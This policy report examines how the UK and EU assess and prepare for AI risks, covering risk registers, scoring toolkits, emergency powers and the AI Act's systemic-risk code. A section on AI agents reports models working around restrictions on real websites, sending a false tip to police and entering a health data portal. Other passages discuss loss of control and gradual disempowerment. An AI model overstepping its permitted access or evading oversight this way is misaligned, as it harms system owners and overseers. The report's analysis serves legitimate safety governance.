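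Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the register works for AI, because the published risk scores do not show how much of each score comes from AI. In April 2026, four MPs (Berry, Collins and colleagues, 2026) asked the government to share with Parliament and the public its analysis for managing the chronic technology risks in the register, including the effects of AI.

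## The UK's chronic risks analysis and AI risk register

In Britain's National Risk Register, AI appears mainly as something that makes other emergencies more likely or more severe. The government assesses AI as a risk of its own in two other documents. The *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers slow, continuing problems. Officials have kept the other, an AI Risk Register, since 2023, but the government does not appear to have published it.

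### Twenty-six risks without probabilities

The Covid-19 Inquiry had called for a better approach to risk assessment, and the UK Government (2025) counted the new analysis among its responses. The public text is a version of a classified document. It covers 26 chronic risks in seven themes:

| Theme | Chronic risks |
|---|---|
| Security | Terrorism; organised crime; fraud and illicit finance |
| Technology and cyber security | Cyber threats; end-to-end encryption; reliance on digital platforms; dominance of global technology companies; AI |
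| Geopolitical | Challenges to international institutions; state threats |
| Environmental | Climate change; biodiversity loss; competition for critical minerals; pollution |
| Societal | Demographic change; harm to vulnerable people; disinformation |
| Biosecurity | Antimicrobial resistance; animal diseases; foodborne diseases; plant pests; engineering biology; use of human biological data |
| Economic | Global supply chains; new financial systems; skills shortages |

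Each has its own assessment except end-to-end encryption, whose effects the government was still reviewing.

The UK Government said at the time that it left chronic risks out of an earlier edition of the National Risk Register to make it easier for emergency planners to use. Chronic risks also need different responses from acute ones. The UK Government's Resilience Action Plan (2025) notes that departments tend to deal with chronic risks by changing policy before the harm occurs, not through an emergency response. An emergency response can't, for example, restore an occupation that AI has replaced.

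The government also decided against giving chronic risks a probability. It explains briefly that these risks are systemic and enduring, which makes the usual scoring less effective. A flood, for example, either happens within five years or doesn't, but AI already does some work that people used to do. The chance that it will replace some jobs is therefore close to 100%, which is of little use to a planner. How many jobs it replaces, and how fast, matters much more. The government could still have estimated the chance that unemployment will pass 10% by 2035, for instance. Leaving out such estimates avoids false precision, but makes it hard to check later whether the government was right.

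The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science used three steps instead. First, they reviewed the published evidence on each risk and had officials and academics challenge their findings. They then used existing government scenarios and workshops to explore how each risk might develop. Finally, they worked out which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another, a step called *impact mapping*.

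The maps come closest to ranking the risks. Challenges to international institutions have the most direct effects on other risks, because countries that don't cooperate find it harder to deal with climate change, terrorism or new technologies. The dominance of a few technology companies affects 19 risks and vulnerabilities, but only two chronic risks affect it, so the UK Government expects it to need its own measures. The government doesn't name AI among the most connected risks, but this is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is, because a link to a biological attack counts the same as a link to fraud.

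### Five kinds of intervention

The UK Government suggests that businesses, charities and public bodies use the analysis in workshops. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short scenarios in which they combine. It keeps the most challenging scenario and works out the consequences over periods from one year to twenty or more. In the government's example, AI-designed ransomware (software that locks an organisation's files until it pays) makes cyber attacks more frequent and severe. Firms try to hire more security staff, but there are too few skilled people, which leaves many firms vulnerable.

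The group then sorts its possible responses into five categories. An electricity network company that chose this scenario might fill them in as follows:

| Category | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigate | What can we change now to reduce the impact? | Separate the control systems from the office network |
| Adapt | What can we change to cope with the impact? | Train existing engineers to respond to attacks |
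| Exploit | What can we take advantage of? | Use AI to find flaws in the company's own software |
| Continue | What can we keep doing regardless? | Rehearse restarting the grid by hand |
| Terminate | What should we begin to close down? | Old controllers that nobody can patch |

"Terminate" is a useful addition to the usual lists of safeguards, because organisations often keep old equipment until someone asks whether it is still needed.

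Finally, the group chooses its three most important measures and considers their cost and how to tell whether they work. The government offers no method for comparing measures, so the choice depends largely on who takes part. The exercise also deals with one organisation at a time. A network company could adapt to the skills shortage by offering higher pay, but it might draw recruits from the local water company and leave that company less well protected. A ministry would do better to train more people, because it has to consider both companies.

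### What the AI entry covers

The AI entry is four pages long and concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable models. The UK Government lists misuse including fraud, disinformation, cyber attacks and the production of child sexual abuse material. It also describes biased decisions, data poisoning (an attacker plants harmful data to distort a system's output) and concerns about privacy and copyright. The structural harms include lost jobs, lower tax revenue, global inequality and the concentration of power in a few companies.

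Some of the evidence was already old in 2025. The claim that the computing power used to train models doubles every three to four months came from a 2023 review, and several references on jobs and bias dated from the same year. For the longer term, the government was unsure how many jobs AI would replace or create. It also thought an arms race between countries might make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse.

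The entry links AI to five other chronic risks: organised crime, fraud, disinformation, harm to vulnerable people and the dominance of technology companies. For example, AI could automate fraud or make false information more convincing. The entry also links AI to two acute risks: cyber attacks, which AI could help attackers make more sophisticated, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, because somebody might use a frontier model to design a biological weapon. Each link has about a sentence of explanation and no estimate of its strength.

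The government's examples of mitigations are the AI Security Institute, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the NHS AI Lab. The Laboratory, announced in 2024, works with universities, intelligence agencies and industry to improve cyber resilience. The NHS AI Lab brings together government, health providers, academics and technology companies. None of these does much about job losses or falling tax revenue. Measures that fill part of this gap appear only in other entries. The entry on skills mentions vocational courses and employment support, and the one on technology companies describes new powers for the competition regulator.

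The entry does not mention loss of control. Its closest remark is that AI may advance faster than safety measures. The omission is surprising because the analysis is supposed to cover long-term problems such as a gradual loss of control. Jarvis cited the analysis when an MP asked him about loss of control, but only the AI Risk Register is known to include such scenarios. The government plans a new edition of the analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

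### How chronic risks affect the scores of acute ones

Officials must show how chronic risks affect each acute risk whenever they update it, because chronic risks can make acute ones more frequent. Climate change does this to floods, and AI may do it to cyber attacks. The UK Government's examples of chronic risks include AI, climate change and reliance on global supply chains. For a cyber attack on a water company, officials would have to consider whether AI lets less skilled attackers succeed, and perhaps whether a shortage of security staff would slow repairs.

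This rule makes AI harder to overlook but spreads the evidence across dozens of separate assessments. Suppose ten unrelated risks each have a 2% chance of happening within five years, and AI raises each chance to 3% (these numbers are invented). All ten stay in the 1–5% band, so no score changes, but the chance that at least one happens rises from about 18% to about 26%. An official responsible for only one of the ten would not see this increase. If the same AI tools helped attackers against several targets, some of the emergencies might also happen together.

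The effects therefore need to be added up, and the Cabinet Office has been developing a tool for this sort of work. The Risk and Insight Navigator holds a digital version of the NSRA and lets analysts examine connections between risks. The UK Government reported in mid-2025 that it was testing the tool for use across departments. The UK Government (2026) is also reviewing the NSRA's method, partly to consider multiple scenarios, and plans to start applying the lessons in 2027.

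### Slow harms that could end in catastrophe

The UK government defines chronic risks as those that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. Some researchers argue that slow damage from AI could end in a permanent catastrophe, whereas "erode" suggests damage that a country can live with for a long time.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to such an outcome in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A *decisive* risk is an abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* risk builds up as smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure systems and economic disruption, reinforce one another and weaken society. Eventually a shock that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. For example, a cyber attack could cut off the power in a country where few people trust official information and no engineer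 can work without AI. An inquiry might record the disaster as a cyber attack, even though the earlier losses of trust and skill were the main cause.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose influence without a final shock. They argue that economies and states serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills most of these roles more cheaply, that dependence weakens and so does people's influence, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Competition keeps the process going because a company or country that insists on using people falls behind. Chin's pathway for gradual loss of control, which runs from lost jobs to lost autonomy, is similar.

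The UK Government warns that automation could reduce income tax revenue because fewer people would be in work. A finance ministry could replace that revenue by taxing AI companies. In Kulveit and colleagues' view, this would create another problem, because a state that no longer depends on its citizens' work has less reason to listen to them. They compare such a state to countries that live on oil revenue. Norway is a counterexample, as it grew rich from oil and stayed democratic, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil. If the comparison holds, governments would need to protect people's influence before revenue shifts from workers to AI companies.

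The main objection is that slow harms leave time to correct them. Voters can demand redistribution, and people can own shares in AI companies even without a job. Kulveit and colleagues reply that correction would become harder over time, because the institutions responsible for it would also depend less on people. Both works are theoretical, and neither shows that the outcome is likely. Machines have also replaced whole occupations before without societies losing control of their governments. But those machines left people with other work to do, so this history is less reassuring if AI can eventually do nearly all work.

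Dividing risks into acute and chronic is still a sensible way to assign work, since a slow loss of influence calls for legislation rather than emergency services, but it is a poor guide to severity. Assessors of acute risks can give catastrophes a top score, but they exclude highly unlikely extremes. Assessors of chronic risks have no severity score, so they do not rank the worst outcome of AI above plant pests. In its advice on workshops, the government warns groups against focusing on "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", which may add to the problem, although it also encourages them not to reject ideas as improbable.

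A modest improvement would be to describe a worst plausible outcome for each chronic risk, with measurable signs that the country is getting closer to it. For AI, these signs might include the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, or the number of essential services that can still run without AI. The UK Government has started work on a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering that would consider the country's ability to respond to a broader range of scenarios. This approach could suit accumulative risks well, because they cause harm largely by weakening that ability.

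### An AI risk register that ministers promised to publish

The science department, DSIT, set up the Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 to bring policymakers and AI experts together. This team owns the AI Risk Register, a list of individual AI risks to national security, the economy and society. Other departments, agencies and regulators help to assess and prepare for the risks in their areas. Feryal Clark, answering for DSIT in September 2024, said the register helps the government track the risks and reduce their likelihood and impact.

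The previous government had promised to publish the AI risk register. Early in 2024 someone in Parliament asked how many risks it contained. In an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, DSIT gave no number but said that publication would begin from spring 2024. A new government took office after the general election that July, and Clark did not mention publication in his September answer. In December Lord Vallance gave no date and said that the government was considering how best to engage the public on its understanding of AI risks. In February 2026 Jarvis added that the register also covers defence. Answers like these seem to be the only public information about the register, and they do not list the risks, their scores or the departments responsible.

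The government has good reasons to keep some of the register secret. A detailed scenario could help an attacker, and frank comments on a company's model might make the company less willing to let the AI Security Institute test the next one. But the government already publishes versions of two classified assessments, the NSRA and the Chronic Risks Analysis, and describes its approach to the NSRA as "transparent by default". A public edition of the register with only each risk's title, broad score and responsible department would reveal very little to an attacker. It would let outside experts point out missing risks, and would show whether anybody is responsible for risks that fall between departments.

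### Scoring AI projects inside departments

Departments have a separate method for the AI they use themselves. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published in September, is for public-sector teams that build, buy or run AI systems. A team looks for risks in nine categories: finance, legal compliance, transparency, fairness, accountability, redress, technical robustness, security, and people and the environment.

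The team scores the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. Past data on AI projects is scarce, so the government recommends combining it with tests of the model, expert judgement and trials. Suppose a department uses AI to sort benefit claims, and the team estimates a 30% chance that a fault will stop the service for six hours. Likelihood and impact both score 3, so the risk scores 9 out of 25.

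The team compares the result with the department's *risk appetite*, the amount of risk its leaders are willing to take, and then chooses among four treatments. For the benefits system, they might look like this:

- **Avoidance:** staff sort the claims without AI.
- **Limitation:** a caseworker checks the AI's decisions, and outside experts test the system for weaknesses.
- **Transference:** a contract makes the supplier pay for some of the losses.
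- **Acceptance:** the department does nothing more because the risk is within its appetite.

Transference needs particular care. One of the UK Government's examples is telling users that they rely on a system's output at their own risk and must verify it themselves. This makes it clearer who is to blame for a mistake, but it only protects claimants from wrongly losing a benefit if somebody actually checks the output. The government also recommends planning a quick response, which it says teams often overlook. If a benefit is wrongly stopped, that could mean making emergency payments while staff correct the error.

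### One probability with two scores

A 30% likelihood scores 3 in the toolkit but 5 in the National Risk Register. The two scales differ in other ways too:

| | National Risk Register | AI Risk Management Toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Band that contains 30% | Over 25% (score 5) | 20–50% (score 3) |
| Period | Two years for malicious risks, five for others | None given |
| What officials score | The worst plausible form of a national risk | Any risk to an AI project |
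| Cost of a "moderate" impact | Hundreds of millions of pounds | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| How the scores combine | Position on a matrix | Multiplication |

Both sets of bands suit their purposes. National emergencies are rare, so planners need to distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 4% chance. Faults in new software are common, so the toolkit can put everything below 5% in one band. The lack of a time period is harder to defend, because a 30% chance of failure within a month is far worse than a 30% chance within ten years.

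The impact scores differ even more. The toolkit counts a loss of more than £1 million or a stoppage of more than 24 hours as catastrophic, while a moderate impact in the register can include up to 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A 30% chance of losing £1.2 million would score 15 in the toolkit (3 × 5). Multiplying the register's scores for a cyber attack on water infrastructure in the same way would give only 12 (4 × 3).

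Even within the toolkit, multiplying likelihood and impact scores can rank a risk with a smaller expected loss above one with a larger expected loss. A 10% chance of losing £2 million scores 10 (2 × 5), and a 60% chance of losing £60,000 scores 12 (4 × 3), but the expected loss is £200,000 for the first and £36,000 for the second. This can happen because the scores put the bands in order but do not show how much larger one band is than another.

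The UK Government encourages departments to share their AI risks with the Central AI Risk Function, which it expects to help decide which causes and treatments to study. Scores alone would be a poor basis for that decision. If departments also gave each risk a percentage probability, a time period and an estimated loss, officials could compare projects with one another and with national risks.

Shared records could also reveal structural harms that no single team would notice. The government lists the loss of human skills as an impact that is hard to quantify, and mentions the difficulty of going back to manual work. If one benefits office stops practising manual processing, its manager may reasonably accept the risk because other offices could help. But if every office does the same, nobody can process claims when a shared AI service fails, even though each manager stayed within the agreed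 limits. The Central AI Risk Function could spot this, but only if departments report the risks they accepted as well as those they treated.

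## Preparing the UK for an AI emergency

Risk registers and scores help officials decide what to prevent. When prevention fails, officials also need to know who is in charge, what that person can order and how to reach the company whose AI is involved. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), which helped write the 2023 lifecycle framework, addressed these questions in a September 2025 report on AI security incidents.

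### Thirty-four proposals for a crisis

The author, CLTR's director of AI policy Tommy Shaffer Shane, was concerned with major incidents in which AI plays a part, such as a terrorist attack or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes the main finding, that the government lacks "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". Existing safeguards depend heavily on AI companies' voluntary commitments, which CLTR considers fragile. Shaffer Shane told TIME that ministers might need action within hours and find that the levers they pulled were "not really attached to anything".

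CLTR borrowed the structure of its plan from British policy on biological threats. It has four objectives:

- **Anticipation:** the government gets information about threats from the most capable AI, so that it can assess risks and plan for different scenarios.
- **Prevention:** government and companies take proportionate steps against known threats.
- **Preparation:** officials regularly test how the whole of society would respond, and leading AI companies take part.
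- **Response:** ministers have strong legal powers to make AI companies act quickly during an acute incident.

The report contains 34 proposals, which CLTR hoped to see in the government's long-delayed AI bill. The central ones are three emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. If an attacker used an American company's model to disable the computers of several hospitals, ministers could demand to know how the attacker had used the model, order the company to close the attacker's accounts and, as a last resort, make it withdraw the model from British users. Closing the accounts or withdrawing the model would have no effect if the attacker had downloaded it.

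CLTR also wants AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting* had already noted that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents involving AI since 2014. In aviation and medicine, authorities record and investigate safety incidents themselves. Journalists are a poor substitute because they can only report what they notice or are told.

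The last main proposal is a national AI Security Strategy modelled on the 2023 Biological Security Strategy. The biological strategy is a good model because it shows that a plan for one kind of danger can be part of a system that prepares for every kind. The UK Government publishes a yearly progress report on the biological strategy's 15 outcomes, so Parliament can see which are falling behind.

Shaffer Shane accepted that Britain would probably face "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". A duty to report incidents and a power to withdraw a model both make demands on American companies, so TIME was only partly right to present the approach as a way for Britain to prepare for AI disasters without regulating the models and annoying Washington. But the power to withdraw a model would affect the companies only in a crisis, whereas a test before every release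 affects them all the time.

### Existing powers and plans

The UK Government's plan for emergencies, the Resilience Action Plan of July 2025, takes an "all hazards" approach. Its three objectives are to assess how resilient the country is, to help the whole of society prepare and to strengthen the public bodies that respond. The 2026 implementation report has one paragraph on AI, which covers deepfakes, cyber attacks and risks to jobs and social trust. The report contains no plan for an AI emergency.

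Much of the UK's general emergency planning would still help in an AI emergency. Officials assessed 23 national response capabilities in 2026 and had a separate team challenge the results. The Cabinet Office has trained more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management since 2023, and the government has held its largest pandemic exercise so far. Local assessments have covered the response to cyber attacks and to the loss of telecommunications, electricity and water.

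The broadest legal power is in the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. Part 1 gives local bodies such as the emergency services a duty to assess risks and plan for them. Part 2 lets ministers make emergency regulations, which can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. Ministers can make them only if the need is urgent and existing law is too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or within seven days of reaching Parliament if either House refuses to approve them.

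According to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), an emergency is an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to welfare includes loss of life and disruption to health services, transport, communications or supplies of money, food, water and energy. An attack that cut off a region's water would qualify whether or not the attacker used AI, but an AI agent copying one company's files probably would not.

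Ministers do have emergency powers, so CLTR's finding is better read as a criticism of how those powers would work in practice. Officials would have to draft the regulations during the incident, and a developer with no British offices could ignore them. Ministers could tell British internet providers to block the developer's service, but this would also cut off its legitimate users. For anything less than a catastrophe, ministers can do little except ask the company for help.

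A review of the Act is due to report in March 2027. The Cabinet Office invited public views until 4 October 2026, particularly on local resilience, the role of mayors and whether the Act should cover central government's own arrangements. AI isn't one of these priorities, but one relevant question is whether more organisations should have duties as responders. Utilities and transport operators already have to cooperate and share information with the emergency services. If the large AI and cloud companies had the same duty, officials would at least know whom to contact.

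### Who would be in charge

Several bodies would have a part in the response:

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| COBR Directorate (Cabinet Office) | Coordinates the government's preparation for and response to the most serious risks |
| Lead government department | Runs planning, response and recovery in its own sector, such as health or water |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Provides technical expertise on cyber attacks |
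| AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tests advanced models, but is not a regulator |

The science department, DSIT, set up the government's AI risk team and AI Risk Register, but by autumn 2026 DSIT's work appeared to have moved to other departments. Parliament had a committee for a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the culture department had added "Digital" to its name. In October Narayan, the AI minister, said that the culture department, the NCSC and AISI were helping to develop plans for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm, but he did not say which of them would lead. A separate AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance reports to the prime minister and oversees the wider programme.

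Reorganisations are normal, but they matter more for AI than for flooding, where officials have dealt with the same rivers for years. An agent incident would be new to the officials managing it. The government planned to publish clearer expectations for lead departments in autumn 2026, which would be a natural place to settle who leads when an AI system causes an emergency in another department's sector.

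### What the government has adopted

In July 2026 members of Parliament complained that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it", as Howse (2026) reported. The government tabled an amendment on AI three months later. Set against CLTR's main proposals, the position in early December 2026 was roughly this:

| Proposal | Position |
|---|---|
| Power to obtain information from AI companies | Partly, through the October amendment, whose reach is disputed |
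| Power to direct AI companies | Partly; the bill covers major cyber incidents |
| Power to restrict access to a model | Not adopted |
| Duty on AI companies to report serious incidents | Not adopted; ministers are considering how to report incidents and near misses |
| Regular exercises with AI companies | None among the exercises in the 2026 implementation report |
| National AI Security Strategy | Not adopted; MPs were still asking for a clear strategy in November |

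The bill's emergency provisions come closest to what CLTR wanted. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, ministers could direct regulators and organisations to take specific steps during a major cyber incident, such as closer monitoring or temporarily isolating a network. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, says organisations covered by the bill would have to report an incident within 24 hours of learning of it and give full details within 72, with a copy to the NCSC. The duty would also cover incidents that could have caused harm but didn't.

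These rules mainly cover the organisations that an attack might hit. An electricity company would have to report a break-in to its systems, but the developer of the AI that carried it out might not have to. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed mandatory incident reporting as a gap.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Most of CLTR's proposals concern what government can make AI companies do. The last three kinds of measure in Bernardi and colleagues' scheme for societal adaptation are a useful complement because they assume that a capability will spread. *Avoidance* makes a harmful use less likely, *defence* stops a harmful use from causing initial damage, and *remedy* limits the consequences of that damage. Bernardi and colleagues apply the scheme to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI systems that make decisions.

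A health ministry that feared an AI agent might disable hospital computers could fill in the three categories like this:

| Kind of measure | Example | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make developers liable for damage their agents cause | Parliament |
| Defence | Patch systems and keep medical devices off the public internet | Hospitals and suppliers |
| Remedy | Practise working from paper records; arrange transfers to other hospitals | Hospitals and emergency planners |

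Only the first row depends on knowing that the intruder is an AI agent. The scheme doesn't show how much to spend on each row, which depends on facts that governments often lack, such as how many hospitals could run on paper records.

AISI has a team that collects facts of this kind. According to AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, its Societal Resilience Team started with four areas: excessive reliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence on AI companions, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. The team does four things, which are easiest to follow with the first area and an electricity grid:

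1. **Mapping use.** Researchers find out which control rooms use AI and for what, including uses that nobody approved.
2. **Measuring vulnerability.** They study which of those control rooms would struggle without it, and whether one failure could spread.
3. **Monitoring.** They develop indicators that show whether dependence is growing.
4. **Testing mitigations.** They check whether a proposed measure, such as a manual drill, works in practice.

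The team also funds outside research through a grant scheme, the Challenge Fund. The team chooses risks that current or near-term AI could cause and that are feasible to track. This is sensible for a small team, but it favours harms that already produce data, such as fraud, over a severe loss of control, which has not happened and so has produced none.

### AI agents on other people's systems

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that, during tests and internal work, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to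 a Philadelphia police website, and *Fortune* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The research institute LawAI noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AISI had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before 24 August. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions an OpenAI agent that got into the data portal of Australia's universal healthcare system.

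All of these look like accidents, because the developers did not intend them. The Australian case was also a security incident for the people who ran the portal, since an outsider had entered their system. The false tip is harder to call a security incident because it arrived through a channel that exists to receive tips, although somebody still had to deal with it.

Whether any of these incidents was a loss of control depends on the definition. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for managing such incidents, uses the International AI Safety Report's definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is hard or impossible. Anthropic's cases don't meet this definition because the company could cut off its models' internet access. But the Cabinet Office's October announcement described loss of control as the risk that autonomous systems "evade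 human oversight", which fits several of the incidents quite well.

In law, the broader definition would be better for a reporting duty, because the purpose of reporting is to learn from failures while they are still harmless. It would be a poor trigger for emergency powers, since a minister could act against a company over a false tip that harmed nobody. A law could use both definitions, with the broad one for reports and a threat of serious harm for emergency orders.

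Suppose an American developer's agent got into a British health portal. The health department would lead because it is responsible for the sector, and the NCSC would help to remove the agent. AISI would probably be best placed to understand the agent's behaviour and may already know the developer's staff. If hospitals began to close, the COBR Directorate would coordinate the wider response. Together these bodies could repair the portal reasonably well, but none of them has clear authority over the developer.

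The available powers have the same weakness. The Civil Contingencies Act would apply only if the intrusion threatened serious disruption across at least one region. Under the cyber bill, ministers could order the health service to isolate its network, which would protect patients but not stop the agent from going elsewhere. According to Smith, the October amendment covers a developer when an energy company or data centre uses its model, because the developer then counts as a critical supplier. But an agent can attack an organisation its developer has never supplied, so the amendment might not apply here unless the developer also supplied some other essential service. Prosecutors would struggle too, because the main British offence of unauthorised access requires a person who knows that the access is unauthorised.

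In practice the government would ask the developer to shut the agent down, and the developer would probably agree. The companies in these incidents disclosed them and had strong reasons to want them to end. A formal power matters more when a company disputes that its agent is responsible, or when shutting the agent down would be very expensive. An outside investigator should also be available in case the agent belongs to AISI, which LawAI's list shows is a real possibility.

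### The risk of abuse

Using a power to switch off an AI service would take away a tool that millions of people use to work, write and find information. This is partly why Smith objects to the October amendment, which would let politicians impose sanctions on companies that refused an inspection or a test. Smith expected a single day of debate to be the only real chance to examine the amendment.

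Supporters of emergency powers can answer that a government without them will improvise in a crisis by looking for some other power to use, and that Parliament can set better limits in advance than during an attack. The Civil Contingencies Act already limits emergency powers through a test of necessity, a short time limit and a vote. A power to restrict a model could have the same limits and a right of appeal to a judge. This is a good answer to the general fear of abuse, but it also supports Smith's complaint about the amendment, because such limits come from the careful debate that Smith thought was missing.

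Smith also worries about access to AI models. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulation, but Britain had no law specifically for the most advanced AI, so other rules or commercial decisions must explain its 7%. The figures are therefore weak evidence of the effect of a power that ministers would use only in an emergency.

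A more practical problem with shutting a model down is that hospitals and control rooms may depend on it, so the order that stops an attack could cause a second emergency. Peers called in September for emergency powers such as an "AI kill switch", and *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported the criticism that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. Ministers would need to know who uses the model before they could safely order a shutdown. AISI's mapping work could provide this information, if it goes far enough.

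### General preparedness or plans for AI

Money for AI plans could instead go on preparations that help in any disaster. Small Wars Journal (2026) draws on the civil defence programmes of Sweden and Taiwan to suggest how the United States could prepare for large cyber attacks and other emergencies. Its suggestions include training volunteers in first aid and search and rescue, keeping local stockpiles and building spare capacity into supply chains. These measures would not depend on a theory of how AI will fail. The NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, since AI is finding weaknesses that have been there for years.

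This argument is right for most of the budget. A hospital with working backups is better protected against nearly everything in the National Risk Register. But stockpiles do not help an official find the right engineer at an AI company in the middle of the night, or judge whether every copy of an agent has stopped. Those tasks need specific plans, with an agreed contact at each developer, a legal power and a yearly exercise. Such plans cost little compared with generators and new computer systems, so pursuing both approaches is limited more by ministers' attention than by money.

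### Whether a response could come in time

Even a well-planned response could be too slow for an incident involving AI agents. A meeting of ministers takes hours to arrange, and a 24-hour reporting deadline is long for software that works without a break. The deadline also starts only when somebody notices the incident. In the Philadelphia case, the false tip took two months to detect and report, and a stricter deadline would not have shortened the time before the company found it.

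Preparing for an AI emergency partly means making decisions in advance. A developer can set its systems to cut an agent's access automatically when it leaves its permitted area, and a hospital can authorise its night staff to disconnect the network without waiting for a manager. Gruetzemacher similarly combines a response, containing the system and neutralising the threat, with infrastructure and institutions that must be built beforehand. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) also want developers to build security in from the start.

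Even a quickly issued order would not stop a model that an attacker had already downloaded, so hospitals and control rooms also need to be able to disconnect from the network and keep running.

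## The European Union's legal list of systemic risks

If a foreign developer's AI agent broke into a British health portal, ministers would mostly have to ask the developer for help. The European Union has tried to set more of developers' duties in advance. Under its AI Act of 2024, companies that build the most capable models must assess and reduce *systemic risks* and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine those that don't. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, whereas the International AI Safety Report uses it to mean a structural harm.

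Leaving a harm off a list matters more when the list creates legal duties, because a company with no duty to look for a harm may never look for it. If a ministry leaves a risk off its planning register, it can add the risk the next year. This difference helps explain why campaigners and legislators argued over individual entries on the EU's list.

### Rules for uses and rules for models

The AI Act contains two separate sets of rules. The first sorts AI systems by what people use them for:

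- **Banned uses** include social scoring, in which an authority or company treats people badly because of unrelated past behaviour.
- **High-risk uses** include ranking job applicants and running safety equipment in an electricity network. They bring duties on testing, data and human oversight.
- **Transparency rules** cover systems such as chatbots, whose users must know that they are talking to a machine.
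- **Other uses**, such as spam filters, have almost no specific duties.

The second set covers general-purpose models, however people use them. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack.

An electricity company might use one such model to control safety equipment, which is a high-risk use, and to draft letters to customers, which is not. The model's developer has the same four duties in both cases.

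The Act's definition of systemic risk has three parts. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on the model.

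The Act first uses computing power to decide which models have systemic risk. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. A developer can contest this presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

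The threshold is easy to check but quickly becomes outdated. The experts who drafted the EU's detailed safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold and consider measures based on capability.

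### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The Act does not list the systemic risks one by one. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, supplied a list in the chapter on safety and security. The Commission had appointed them as independent experts to lead the drafting. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties, although following it is not conclusive proof. Signatories must always assess four specified risks:

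| Specified risk | What the developer has to consider |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Whether the model makes attacks or accidents easier to cause or more harmful |
| Loss of control | Whether people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
| Cyber offence | Whether the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically |
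| Harmful manipulation | Whether the model could help to distort the beliefs or behaviour of many people, or of important decision-makers |

Cyber offence is a misuse risk, loss of control is mostly an accident risk, and the other two can be either. None of the four is a structural risk, such as job losses or dependence on one supplier.

Companies must also look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and the concentration of power. Companies then study the nature and sources of each risk. Speed, irreversibility and the ability to set off other harms count towards treating a risk as systemic, but the risk must still meet the three parts of the legal definition.

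### Cyber offence from scenario to incident report

If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in industrial software, its developer can't dismiss the subject as irrelevant, because cyber offence is a specified risk. The developer has to write at least one scenario, such as a criminal group using the model to shut down a regional electricity network, and then model how the capability could lead to the blackout.

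Next, the developer gathers evidence. Some of it is not specific to the model, such as records of past attacks or interviews with experts. The rest comes from testing the model, which must include open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour. One test could compare how far people get in attacking a simulated network with and without the model.

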